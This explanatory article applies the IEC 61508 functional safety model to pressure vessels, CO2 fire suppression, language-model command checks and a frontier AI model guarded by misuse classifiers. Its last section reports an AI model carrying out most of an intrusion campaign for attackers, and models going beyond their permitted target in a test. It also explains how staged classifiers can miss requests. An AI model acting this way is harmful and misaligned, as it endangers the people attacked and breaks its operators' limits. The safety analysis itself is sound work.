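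The third edition will probably keep this arrangement. IEC's list of changes includes a clearer distinction between the SIL that a function requires and a component's "systematic capability", which is a measure of confidence that the component's design is good enough for a given SIL. For Part 5, which contains the methods for setting SILs, IEC lists only updated references and alignment with the other parts as significant changes.

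## Harm caused by the protective system itself

The shutdown function on the pressure vessel meets SIL 3 if it fails no more than once in 2,000 demands. This leaves a risk of 10⁻⁵ deaths a year from over-pressure that the function does not stop. A protective system can also hurt people when it responds to every demand, and IEC 61508 treats different kinds of harm differently.

| What happens | Example on the vessel | Treatment in IEC 61508 |
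|---|---|---|
| The function does not act when needed | The feed valve sticks open while the pressure climbs | A dangerous failure, whose rate the SIL limits |
| The function acts when it should not | A faulty sensor closes the valve at normal pressure | A "safe" failure, whose rate the SIL does not limit |
| The hardware hurts someone directly | A technician touches a live terminal in the control cabinet | Outside the scope of the standard |
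| The function acts correctly and still hurts someone | The valve closes on a real over-pressure, and a worker dies during the restart | No failure, so it counts only if the hazard analysis includes it |

### Dangerous and "safe" failures

A dangerous failure stops a safety function from acting when needed, or makes it less likely to act. *Safe vs Dangerous*, a post by the chip maker Analog Devices, explains that since 2010 a failure has counted as safe only if it makes the system trip, meaning go to a safe state, or makes a trip more likely.

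The post gives the example of a toxic gas sensor with a fault that shifts its reading by one percentage point. If the sensor reads low, it is less likely to raise the alarm in time, so the failure counts as dangerous, whereas a high reading raises the alarm early and counts as safe. Engineers could also argue that neither fault has any effect, because the sensor's stated accuracy is plus or minus two points.

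The word "safe" refers only to the state of the equipment. If the vessel's feed valve closes for no reason, the failure counts as safe because the vessel cannot over-pressurise, even if somebody gets hurt while restarting the plant. A 2013 ISO technical report for the oil and gas industry defines the term more carefully. Under that definition, which the International Association of Drilling Contractors reproduces in its lexicon under *Safe Failure*, a failure is safe "only with regard to a given safety function".

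Safe failures can raise a component's safe failure fraction, which engineers calculate on one route to compliance. It is the share of safe and dangerous failures that are either safe or detected by self-checks. If a component has 5 safe failures, 4 detected dangerous failures and 1 undetected dangerous failure in a million hours, the fraction is 9/10, or 90%. If it has 15 safe failures instead of 5, it fails more often, but the fraction rises to 19/20, or 95%. A higher fraction allows engineers to use less redundant hardware. In 2010 IEC excluded failures that have no effect on the safety function from the calculation, but spurious trips still raise the fraction.

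Engineers usually have good reasons to prefer a system that trips too easily. For example, they may use compressed air to hold the feed valve open against a spring, so that the valve closes if the air supply fails. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* notes that such a system is therefore prone to interrupting the process when nothing is wrong.

Adding sensors can reduce either problem, depending on how engineers combine them. Suppose each pressure sensor misses a real over-pressure once in 100 demands and falsely reads high 0.5 times a year. Suppose also that the sensors fail independently, and that staff notice and repair a false reading within a day.

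| Arrangement | Missed over-pressures | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 years |
| Two sensors, either can trip the plant | 1 in 10,000 | 1 a year |
| Two sensors, both must agree | About 1 in 50 | About 1 in 730 years |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | About 1 in 3,400 | About 1 in 240 years |

An engineer who considered only dangerous failures would choose two sensors that can each trip the plant, but this arrangement also causes the most spurious trips. Three sensors perform well on both dangerous failures and spurious trips. IADC's *Critical Safe Failure* points out that with three sensors, the first false reading does not trip the plant but a second one does. Common cause failures would make the actual figures worse.

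### Fowler's equation

Fowler brings these effects together in one equation:

δR(act) = δR(max) − δR(l) − δR(c)

Here δR(act) is the actual risk reduction, and δR(max) is the reduction the safety function would achieve if it never failed. δR(l) is the part lost through failure to act, and δR(c) is the new risk from corrupt action, Fowler's term for incorrect or spurious operation.

The maximum risk reduction depends on what the function does and how well it does it, such as how quickly the valve closes. It is generally smaller than the EUC risk (the risk without any protection), because the function can't fully deal with some hazardous situations.

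Failure to act only makes the risk reduction smaller. Even if the function never worked, people would face no more than the EUC risk. Corrupt action adds a new risk, so in principle it could make a plant more dangerous than it would be with no protection.

Corrupt action is a wider category than safe failure in IEC 61508, though a spurious trip counts as both. If the signals at a pedestrian crossing show green to traffic and pedestrians at once, that is also corrupt action, but under IEC 61508 it would be a dangerous failure because the signals no longer keep the two apart.

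Engineers cannot establish that a plant is safe by analysing failures alone, because the equation subtracts the two losses from a maximum, and such an analysis estimates only the losses. Suppose that in one over-pressure out of 100, the pressure in the vessel rises faster than the valve can close. The EUC risk is 0.02 deaths a year, so even a perfectly reliable function would leave 0.02 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths a year, twenty times the tolerable risk. An analysis of the function's failures would not reveal this, because the valve closes every time at its specified speed.

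Fowler wants engineers to first assume that the protective function never fails and check that it would reduce the EUC risk by more than necessary. The excess limits how much risk the function can add by failing or acting incorrectly.

Fowler also suggests combining total loss, ineffectiveness and corrupt behaviour into a single failure probability, and equates this with the "target failure measure" from which IEC 61508 derives a SIL. Equating the two seems too generous to the standard, because its definition of the target failure measure refers only to dangerous failures. An engineer who follows the wording would leave out spurious trips.

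### The criticism of rail and air traffic practice

The equation is the basis for Fowler's complaint that some safety assessments in European rail and air traffic management study mainly the failures of protective systems. The complaint goes back to *Functional Safety by Design* (Fowler, 2015), which used two transport examples to argue that following an industry's process standards would lead to an incomplete solution. In a later paper, Fowler identifies the practices as the safety assessment methodology of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, and the 1999 version of the railway standard EN 50126.

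The railway standard has since changed, and its 2017 version states that meeting its requirements, together with those of other suitable standards, makes it unnecessary to demonstrate compliance with IEC 61508. Fowler and Graebner (2023), in *An IEC 61508 Viewpoint on the Safety Assessment of Railway Control Systems*, call this "rather bold". They have found no evidence that it is justified for today's increasingly automated railways, and they invite readers to show them where the railway standards meet the requirements discussed in the paper.

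The equation supports the general point well, because analysing the two losses cannot reveal the maximum. The criticism of current railway practice is less well supported. Fowler and Graebner say that they did not set out to compare the railway standards with IEC 61508 in detail, so their failure to find evidence counts for less than it would after a thorough search. Fowler is also an author of all three papers.

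### Restarts at the pressure vessel

Spurious trips can be dangerous because they disturb the plant and require a restart. In a summary of the 2013 ISO report, Standards Norway (2016) mentions that pressure can rise after a shutdown in oil and gas production, and that accidents often occur during restarts. In *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, Lundteigen and Rausand (2008) also list stress on the affected components as a possible effect.

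Suppose the vessel has no relief valve and the shutdown function alone reduces the over-pressure risk to the tolerable 10⁻⁵ deaths a year. The function also trips spuriously 0.5 times a year, and each trip has a 10⁻⁴ chance of killing someone. The spurious trips then contribute 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ deaths a year, which is five times the tolerable risk, even though the function meets its SIL 3 target.

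Genuine trips also require a restart. The pressure gets too high 0.1 times a year, and the function almost always responds correctly. If these restarts are as dangerous as those after spurious trips, they contribute about 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵ deaths a year, which equals the whole tolerable risk, even though only the ordinary control system has failed.

| Source of risk | Events a year | Chance of a death in each event | Deaths a year |
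|---|---|---|---|
| Over-pressure that the function does not stop | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Restart after a spurious trip | 0.5 | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Restart after a genuine trip | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | | | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |

In Fowler's equation, the deaths after genuine trips lower the maximum risk reduction, because they would occur even if the function never failed. The maximum is 0.02 − 0.00001 = 0.01999. Subtracting 0.00001 for failure to act and 0.00005 for corrupt action gives an actual reduction of 0.01993. The remaining risk is 7 × 10⁻⁵, as shown in the table.

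The shutdown function reduces the risk to 0.35% of what it would be without the function. A function that failed on 0.35% of demands and had no side effects would be in the SIL 2 band, so the shutdown function reduces risk about as well as an ordinary SIL 2 function, although it qualifies for SIL 3.

Making the function more reliable would barely help, because the restarts would still cause 6 × 10⁻⁵ deaths a year even if it never missed an over-pressure. Adding a second sensor that could trip the plant by itself would probably make things worse, because it would cause more spurious trips.

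These results depend on the invented 10⁻⁴ chance of a death. If the chance were 10⁻⁶, all the restarts together would add only 6 × 10⁻⁷ deaths a year, and engineers could reasonably ignore them. But engineers need an estimate of the chance to know whether they can, and the SIL calculation does not require one.

### Deaths from carbon dioxide systems

Some fire-suppression systems flood a room with carbon dioxide. The gas leaves no residue, does not conduct electricity and puts out most fires. But flooding a whole room requires a concentration of at least 34%, and above 17% people can lose consciousness and die within a minute.

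The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) searched government, military and industry records from several countries for accidents with carbon dioxide fire suppression systems. Its 2000 review, *Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant*, reports 51 incidents since 1975, with 72 deaths and 145 injuries. Including older records, the totals are 62 incidents, 119 deaths and 152 injuries. All the deaths that EPA attributes to the gas were from asphyxiation.

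EPA also lists causes for 35 incidents, at least one of which happened before 1975. Grouping its categories gives the following counts.

| Circumstances of the discharge | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Maintenance or repair of the carbon dioxide system | 9 |
| Maintenance of something else nearby | 8 |
| Fire | 7 |
| Testing or training | 4 |
| False alarm | 3 |
| Faulty installation or component | 2 |
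| Operator error | 2 |

Almost half the incidents happened during maintenance. On one US Navy ship, a worker repairing an overhead light slipped and stepped on the valve that released the gas. At a US factory, workers set off the system while installing something near one of its detectors. On the *USS Sumter*, sailors had skipped three of the four preliminary steps on their maintenance card.

IEC 61508 does not classify most of these events well. A room full of carbon dioxide can't burn, so it is in its safe state with respect to fire. If an electronic detector releases the gas by mistake, the failure counts as "safe". If a worker steps on the valve, the system has not failed, because the valve worked normally. In five of the seven incidents during fires, people released the gas on purpose, so the system may have worked as its designers intended.

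The figures do not show how dangerous these systems are compared with fires. EPA counted only discharges that hurt somebody, and organisations had no duty to report them. One aluminium company had about 600 discharges a year, so harmless discharges are probably far more common than harmful ones. EPA did not estimate how many people the systems had saved. The count also over-represents accidents without a fire, because records of fire deaths often omit which extinguishing agent was used.

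The regulations described in the review already include safeguards against harm from the protective system. The US Coast Guard requires an alarm at least 20 seconds before the gas flows on passenger ships with larger systems, and two separate manual controls so that one mistake does not release it. The US National Fire Protection Association requires a lock-out, a device that prevents a discharge while people unfamiliar with the system are in the room. EPA attributes most of the accidents to people not following procedures like these. That may well be right, but IEC 61508 also expects engineers to allow for predictable behaviour, such as a rushed maintenance crew skipping steps.

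### Which standard covers the rest

The simplest defence of IEC 61508 is that it was never meant to cover every hazard of a protective system. Its scope excludes hazards from the electronic equipment itself, such as electric shock, which other standards cover, and the 2025 draft keeps this exclusion. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the current version of the functional safety standard for machines, has the same exclusion and refers readers to IEC 60204-1 for electric shock.

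ILNAS, Luxembourg's standards body, lists a standard for industrial control systems that covers only hazards within the control system itself. The standard leaves out hazards from the process under control and refers to IEC 61508 for any activities of the system that could affect the safety of that process.

This arrangement makes sense for electric shock, since a live terminal is dangerous in much the same way whatever the cabinet is for. The danger of a restart, however, depends on the plant. The ISO report gives guidelines for estimating how often spurious trips occur and for balancing them against dangerous failures, but these guidelines do not require anyone to meet a particular figure.

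IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider hazards that a safety function adds. According to IEC's answer in *How Do I Take Account Of Hazards*, republished by the automation company Omron, engineers should carry out a further hazard and risk analysis when they develop the requirements for the safety-related system, and identify any states of that system that could lead to a hazardous situation. The answer cites clause 7.4.2.1 of Part 1, which requires engineers to analyse hazards again when a later decision may change the basis of an earlier one.

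Adding a shutdown function to a vessel is such a decision. The owner who met the SIL 3 target but never looked at the restarts would therefore not have complied with the standard, and it would be unfair to blame IEC 61508 for the result. The word "states" also matters. A tripped plant and a room full of gas are states of the protective system whether it acted correctly or by mistake, so the further analysis should find the harm in both cases.

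The requirement is still easier to neglect than a SIL. Engineers have to show a number for dangerous failures, but the standard has no corresponding bands for spurious trips. A note to the definition of a safety-related system also lists the system's failure among the events leading to a hazard, but does not mention harm from its correct operation.

### Redrawing the boundary

Engineers can do the further analysis by treating the vessel, its control system and the shutdown function together as the new EUC. Restarts then become an ordinary hazard of this equipment, and engineers can look for a safety function that deals with them.

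For the vessel, this could be an interlock that prevents a restart until everybody has left the area. If the interlock works nine times out of ten, the risk from restarts falls from 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁶ deaths a year. To keep the total at 10⁻⁵, the shutdown function then has to leave no more than 4 × 10⁻⁶, so it may fail only once in 5,000 demands instead of once in 2,000, which is still within SIL 3. The owner could also reduce the number of spurious trips, for example by using three sensors and tripping only when at least two agree.

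Fowler and Graebner's example of a hypothetical metro that replaces its signalling with automatic train control shows that such a boundary is quite natural. Their EUC is the movement of the trains, and they list emergency braking among its properties, although an emergency brake is there to protect people. They derive safety requirements only for the new control system and assume that earlier assessment and monitoring have established the safety of the basic train.

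Analysts need the old boundary as well as the new one, because they still have to set the target for the shutdown function from the unprotected vessel. If they looked only at the protected vessel, they would find a risk of 7 × 10⁻⁵ deaths a year and conclude that they needed only a modest improvement.

Engineers also have to repeat the analysis when they replace one protective system with another. EPA wrote its review because the United States was phasing out halon, a fire-suppression gas that damages the ozone layer, and people used to halon might not know how dangerous carbon dioxide is. Replacing halon with carbon dioxide doesn't change how often a computer room catches fire, so an analysis of the room without its protection would find nothing new. But a leak that the staff might have survived with halon could now kill them.

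## Where IEC and ISO documents place AI

Part 3 of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 includes a table that grades software design techniques by SIL. It lists "artificial intelligence / fault correction" as "not recommended" for SIL 2, 3 and 4, which a reader could easily take as a ban on AI in demanding safety functions.

Part 7 describes the AI systems IEC had in mind. They might predict faults from trends, correct them, and support maintenance and supervision, using rules that engineers derive from the specification and check against it. They sound more like the rule-based expert systems of earlier decades than neural networks that learn from examples.

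Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the row is a warning against control systems that change themselves in response to a fault, because such systems would be unpredictable. IEC gives dynamic reconfiguration the same grade. On this reading, the row does not apply to an AI system that does the control job from the start, because that system is part of the design and not a reaction to a fault. The reading fits the wording, but the rest of Part 3 remains an obstacle. It is written for software that developers write to a specification, whereas a neural network gets most of its behaviour from data.

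Braband, of Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, also proposed a way to assess such systems. In the hazard analysis, engineers treat a control system as a black box, so they can set its SIL in the usual way whether or not it contains AI. To show that the system meets the SIL, Braband and Schäbe would treat the trained AI model as a statistical model with a probability of error and give it part of the failure budget that the SIL allows.

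Suppose an AI model decides when to close the feed valve on the pressure vessel. With the relief valve in place, the whole shutdown function is allowed to fail on 5% of demands. If the sensors and the feed valve account for 2%, the AI model is allowed to miss 3 over-pressures in 100. Without the relief valve, the shutdown function is allowed to fail only once in 2,000 demands, and the AI model is allowed only part of that failure rate.

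An error probability measured in training holds only if the plant in use resembles the training data, so Braband and Schäbe require every copy of the system to work in an environment similar to the one it learned from. They also considered relying on a record of failure-free operation, but even SIL 1 would require 3 × 10⁶ hours, or about 340 years. They concluded that assessors would have to analyse the AI model itself.

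### Three uses of AI

In January 2024, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence published the technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2024), which offers guidance but sets no requirements. According to *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), the subcommittee wrote the report in liaison with the team that maintains IEC 61508, and the report takes its definitions of harm, hazard and equipment under control (EUC) from the 2010 edition of that standard.

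TR 5469 covers three uses of AI. On the pressure vessel, they could look like this:

- **AI inside a safety function:** an AI model reads the sensors and decides when to close the feed valve.
- **Non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment:** an AI model controls the feed and the temperature, and a conventional shutdown function closes the valve if the pressure gets too high.
- **AI as a tool for designing safety functions:** an AI model writes or tests the code of a conventional shutdown function.

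When an AI system controls the equipment and a conventional function shuts it down, the AI system is the EUC control system in the EUC model. Egawa and Mariani's diagram of functional safety shows a control system, the equipment and the safety functions, and labels the danger "risk of misdirected energy". That label describes blades and boilers well, but not a wrong answer to a medical question.

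The ISO/IEC guidance also covers only part of risk reduction. Engineers should first try to make the design inherently safe, then add guards and protective devices, and finally tell users about the remaining risk. The guidance places functional safety in the second step and offers no method for AI in the other two. It therefore doesn't cover an AI model that proposes a less dangerous chemical process or writes the warnings for operators.

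### Usage levels

TR 5469 gives an example classification scheme with two axes. One axis, the usage level, describes where the AI is and how much it can affect a safety function. The right-hand column below applies the levels to the vessel.

| Level | Role of the AI | Possible example on the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions | It decides when to close the feed valve |
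| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but without automated decisions | It looks for signs that the valve is starting to stick |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | It writes the code that triggers the valve |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions by the function | It helps to develop a display of the valve's condition |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | It controls the process and changes how often the pressure gets too high |
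| D | Outside the safety function and well enough separated to have no effect on it | It schedules deliveries on an isolated computer |

An AI system that controls the equipment will often be at level C. ISO/IEC's example for this level is an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system. Suppose an AI controller saves energy by running the vessel closer to its pressure limit, so that the pressure gets too high once a year instead of 0.1 times a year. The EUC risk rises from 0.02 to 0.2 deaths a year, and the protection now has to reduce the risk by a factor of 20,000 instead of 2,000. The shutdown function would need SIL 4 instead of SIL 3 without the relief valve, or SIL 2 instead of SIL 1 with it. In either case, the existing shutdown function would no longer be adequate, even though it hasn't changed.

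An improvement counts for much less. If the AI controller reduced the frequency to once in 100 years, engineers could claim a frequency no lower than about 0.088 events a year, because they cannot claim a rate below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for an ordinary control system. The required SIL would stay the same.

### Technology classes

The other axis is the technology class, which depends on how well engineers can show that the AI has the properties a safety function needs.

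- **Class I:** developers can build and review the AI using existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify further methods, such as additional testing, that would achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and nobody can identify a set of methods that would fill the gap.

The class applies to the AI in a particular application, not to a type of algorithm. ISO/IEC notes that an AI model can be transparent and fairly complete where a known scientific relationship links its inputs to its outputs. A small model that estimates pressure from temperature and volume might therefore reach class I. No such relationship is known for a network that recognises people in camera images, so it would have to rely on the additional methods of class II, if they are good enough.

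For AI that cannot meet existing standards directly, ISO/IEC divides the work into three stages. Egawa and Mariani list these as acquiring data, inducing knowledge from it, and processing inputs to produce outputs. At each stage, developers choose the properties that matter, such as robustness, then choose methods for achieving them and criteria for accepting the result.

ISO/IEC warns that an AI system may have no specification to test against, that tests can cover only a limited part of its behaviour, and that its performance may drift. A model that keeps learning in use gradually becomes less like the version engineers tested.

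Egawa and Mariani describe three architectures that can help when AI has a safety-relevant role. In one, a simpler non-AI function takes over when a detector finds unsafe conditions, even if its only action is to do nothing. In another, a supervisor restricts the AI to a set of actions known to be safe. Where neither is possible, several AI models can vote on the output. The models should have different training data, labelling rules and development teams so that they are less likely to make the same mistake.

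### The third edition of IEC 61508

IEC's 2025 drafts of the third edition use these classes, under the name "software technology classes", to define the standard's scope. The draft of Part 1 applies the standard to class I software, and to class II software in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification that builds on TR 5469. The scope clause does not list class III. A note adds only that safety integrity levels can apply to the *hardware* running software of any of the three classes.

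For class III, a company could therefore show that a processor meets the SIL 2 hardware requirements. Meeting them would limit how often the processor fails, but would not show whether the AI model running on it recognises a dangerous situation. A buyer who saw "SIL 2" on the product could easily miss the difference.

In the draft of Part 3, by contrast, IEC (2025) states that the software requirements apply to class I and also to "software technology class II and III". This wording doesn't make class II conditional on TS 22440, but a note in IEC's scope text refers readers to TR 5469 and TS 22440 for further details. Read literally, the draft wording applies the software requirements to class III AI, which the general requirements leave out.

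The mismatch looks more like a drafting error than a policy. The two drafts also cite different clauses of Part 4 for the definitions of the classes. Part 1 cites clauses 3.2.15 to 3.2.17, but the contents list of IEC's draft of Part 4 gives clause 3.2.17 as "direct verification", a term about software tools. The foreword to Part 3 limits its AI requirements to references to outside guidance, so mentioning class III in the scope adds no method for making it safe. If IEC follows that foreword strictly, the old advice against AI fault correction should also be removed.

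IEC has not published the final text, and its public summaries do not settle the question. The summary of Part 1 mentions AI, but the list of significant changes to Part 3 does not.

The third edition of IEC 61508 may also appear before TS 22440, the specification it relies on for class II. Part 1 of TS 22440 contains the requirements, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's project entry, still gives it only a planned document number. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains worked examples and is catalogued as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, closed in April 2026. If the third edition comes out in early 2027 as expected, developers of class II software could have to follow requirements that ISO and IEC have not yet published.

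The specification will cover roughly the same three uses as TR 5469. But the DIN entry describes safety functions that protect "a system using AI technology", where TR 5469 refers to AI-controlled equipment. The new wording could include more systems, because an AI system can affect people without controlling any equipment. The scope will depend largely on how the final requirements use that phrase.

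### AI outside the protective system

The classes restrict AI that carries out safety functions, but not AI in the EUC or in a control system that nobody has designated as safety-related. A chemical company could let a class III AI model run a reactor without breaching the scope clause in the draft of Part 1. The company would still have to include the model in the hazard analysis and respect the limit on the credit it can claim for ordinary control systems.

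Engineers need evidence to claim even the lowest dangerous failure rate the limit allows. If they rely on operating experience alone, they need about 3 × 10⁵ hours without a dangerous failure, by the same calculation as for software tests. That is 34 years at one plant, or one year at 34 identical plants. If the developer retrains the AI model halfway through, the earlier hours may no longer count. Without such evidence, engineers should assume that the controller fails more often and design the protection accordingly.

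This arrangement makes sense as long as the protection does not depend on the controller. A shutdown function that closes a valve at a set pressure works the same way whether the pressure rose because of a worn sensor or a strange output from an AI model. Engineers can therefore protect people without understanding the AI model, and it would be odd to ban an AI controller that a good shutdown function makes safe.

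The weak point is the list of hazards. A conventional controller with one valve can go wrong in only a few ways, but an AI controller with access to fifty valves, pumps and heaters could combine them in ways the analysts never considered. The problem is larger for a general-purpose AI model, which has no fixed set of outputs for them to check.

If the company wants more credit for its AI controller than the limit allows, it has to treat the controller as safety-related. The classes then apply again, because the draft of Part 1 covers safety-related control systems as well as protection systems. The draft offers no way to treat a controller with class III software as safety-related. The same difficulty arises where control itself keeps people safe throughout normal operation, as in railway signalling.

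### Typed commands to industrial controllers

Some factories are starting to put language models between operators and machines, and the split between equipment and protection still works well there. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, mention a spray-coating machine whose settings a language model can change without a safety check. In November 2026 they published a test of whether language models can judge if a typed command is safe.

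In the main example, an operator types "Set machine speed to 100 RPM". The machine has a light curtain, a row of light beams that detects a person reaching in. The command is acceptable if the curtain is clear and dangerous if something is blocking it. The wording is the same in both cases, so the text alone can't show whether the command is dangerous.

Taukoor and colleagues prove this as follows. If a system sees only the text and allows the command with probability *q*, it is right with probability *q* when the curtain is clear and 1 − *q* when the curtain is blocked. On average, it gets *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 of the two cases right, whatever the value of *q*. Always allowing, always denying and tossing a coin all give this result, and so would a far more capable AI model that saw only the text.

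The experiment used 15 pairs of cases for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Each pair combined one command with two machine states that required opposite answers. In 12 pairs, the two states differed in only one value, such as the tank level or the position of a lock. Four language models judged each case with the command alone, then with the safety rules added, and finally with the machine's current state as well. Each model answered five times, and the most frequent answer counted. A pair counted as correct only if both answers were right.

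| Language model | Command only | With rules | With rules and machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

Without the machine state, the models received identical inputs for both cases in a pair, so the three pairs they got right came from random variation. Adding the state helped three of the four models. When the researchers swapped the two states within each pair, Mistral Small reversed both answers correctly in 14 pairs and Qwen in 11, so these two models were responding to the state's values.

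Scoring in pairs also showed that, given the command alone, Mistral 7B allowed everything and Mistral Small denied everything, which ordinary accuracy hid. Across all 50 test cases, their accuracies were 34% and 66%, and Mistral Small scored higher only because 33 of the cases were unsafe. In the terms of IEC 61508, a check that denies everything has no dangerous failures and many "safe" ones, and operators would probably soon find a way around it.

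Guards that read only the text did no better on this kind of danger. Llama Guard 3, an AI model that screens text for harmful content, flagged none of the 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also flagged 26 of 49 commands that the researchers had labelled harmless under normal conditions. A system can answer other questions from the text, such as whether a requested speed is outside the permitted range, if it also knows the range. Mistral 7B denied 8 of 35 out-of-range commands without the rules and 32 with them.

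These results are weak evidence about language models in general, because the four models were small, the test had only 15 pairs, and the researchers wrote the commands and most of the rules. They also supplied clean, complete state values and never sent a command to a machine. Stronger models would probably use the state better, but without it they would face the same limit.

Taukoor and colleagues recommend checking the language model's output with a separate program. The model turns the operator's words into a proposed change, and the program reads the machine's state from a trusted source, applies all the rules, and allows or denies the change. Their own rule program was bound to get every case right because the same rules had defined the right answers, but the result does show that the rules and the state contain enough information to decide.

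In the EUC model, the language model belongs to the control system, and the rule check is a protective measure. The check doesn't depend on why the model proposed a change, and engineers can test it against a short list of variables. It covers only the dangers that someone has written a rule for. Taukoor and colleagues do not claim that the check complies with IEC 61508, and they want to keep the interlocks in the machine's own controller. If someone reaches through the light curtain just after the check has allowed a command, the machine still has to stop.

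## Treating an AI model as the equipment under control

In the factory test, the language model is part of the control system and the danger comes from a machine. A general-purpose AI model that writes software and answers questions for millions of people does not control such a machine. It does the useful work itself, so in the EUC model it has to be the equipment under control, like the blade or the vessel.

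Claude Fable 5 is a convenient example because its developer, Anthropic, keeps much of the protection in separate software and has defined what happens when that protection acts. When Anthropic launched the AI model in June 2026, it judged that the model's skills in cybersecurity and biology could help people cause serious damage, so it added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. They cover requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing product. If a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told.

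### Assigning the parts

| Term in IEC 61508 | Pressure vessel | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| EUC | The vessel and its contents | The AI model and any tools it can operate |
| EUC control system | The controller for feed and temperature | The users' requests, the product's standing instructions, and the software that links the AI model to its tools |
| Demand | The pressure gets too high | Someone asks for help that could lead to serious harm |
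| Safety function | Close the feed valve | Detect the request or the answer, and stop Fable 5 from responding |
| Safe state | The feed is closed | Opus 4.8 answers, or no AI model does |
| Dangerous failure | The valve stays open | The classifiers let the request through |
| Spurious trip | The valve closes at normal pressure | A harmless biology question goes to Opus 4.8 |

IEC's definition of the EUC does not obviously cover an AI model, which is a large set of numbers that computers use to produce text. The definition could cover the computers, and Fowler has extended it to road traffic. But the danger of Fable 5 comes from what the model can do, not from the computers. The analyst therefore has to describe the model's capabilities, which is much harder than describing a tank.

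The control system is the part of the IEC 61508 model that fits an AI model most awkwardly. On the vessel, the controller and the operators try to keep the pressure within limits. A person typing to Fable 5 steers it in much the same way, but a few of these people want to cause harm, and when one of them succeeds, the control system has worked as that person intended.

Handing a request to Opus 4.8 is a safe state closer to a car's reduced-power mode than to a stationary blade, because Opus 4.8 can still give harmful help. The handoff is safe only if that help adds little to what the person could get elsewhere. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) argues that Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 does, because the classifiers fired on all of the company's tests of hacking ability. The classifiers can also block a request without offering a substitute,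 which is a stricter safe state.

A safety function also has to reach the safe state in time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that check an answer in small batches while the AI model is producing it, so the system can cut the answer off partway. To reduce computation, a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a better classifier. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The two stages resemble two pressure sensors that must agree before the plant trips. This arrangement keeps false alarms rare, but a miss at either stage lets the request through, so the developers set the first stage to trigger easily.

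Some AI models also take actions, such as moving money or installing software, and the EUC model fits guards on actions better than guards on text. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places such a guard at the last point where the system can still deny an action. The guard checks the fully specified action, such as a transfer with its exact amount and recipient, and must check it again if it changes after approval. The safe state is that the transfer does not happen.

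Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, ran a small test of their guard program on money transfers. It gave the specified result in all 34 fixed cases and in 15 further checks, which included altering an approved action. They present this as evidence that the design runs, not that it is ready for use. The guard also offers no protection if the AI model can move the money another way.

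### Dangerous help as normal operation

A hazard in IEC 61508 need not involve a fault, and this idea applies well to AI models. Suppose an AI model finds a weakness in a hospital's network and explains how to exploit it. It can do this equally well for the hospital's security staff and for someone who wants to shut the hospital down. Like a blade's sharpness, this skill makes the equipment both useful and dangerous.

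*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used the company's coding tool to attempt intrusions into about thirty organisations. The AI model carried out most of the operation on its own. An analysis that listed only malfunctions would have missed this hazard, because the model was competently following the attackers' instructions.

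IEC 61508 also requires engineers to consider malevolent action when they list hazards, so the EUC model still covers deliberate attacks. Sabotage causes few of the over-pressures in a chemical plant, but nearly every demand that matters on Fable 5's cybersecurity guard comes from a person who wants something harmful.

AI models also have the more familiar kind of hazard, in which the equipment departs from what the user wanted. OpenAI tested whether AI models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Better training can reduce this hazard. It does not protect against dangerous help in the same way, because a more accurate model can do more harm through its correct answers, even though it does less through its wrong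 ones.

### Testing with the safeguards off

IEC 61508 requires engineers to estimate the EUC risk as if no protection existed, and AI developers have arrived at a similar practice. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off, because it considers the underlying capability "most relevant to our risk assessment". In one test, the model turned known Firefox crashes into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, in a setup without some of the browser's usual defences. With its safeguards on, Fable 5.1 would have looked about as capable as Opus 4.8, and the test would have given very little indication of how good those safeguards need to be.

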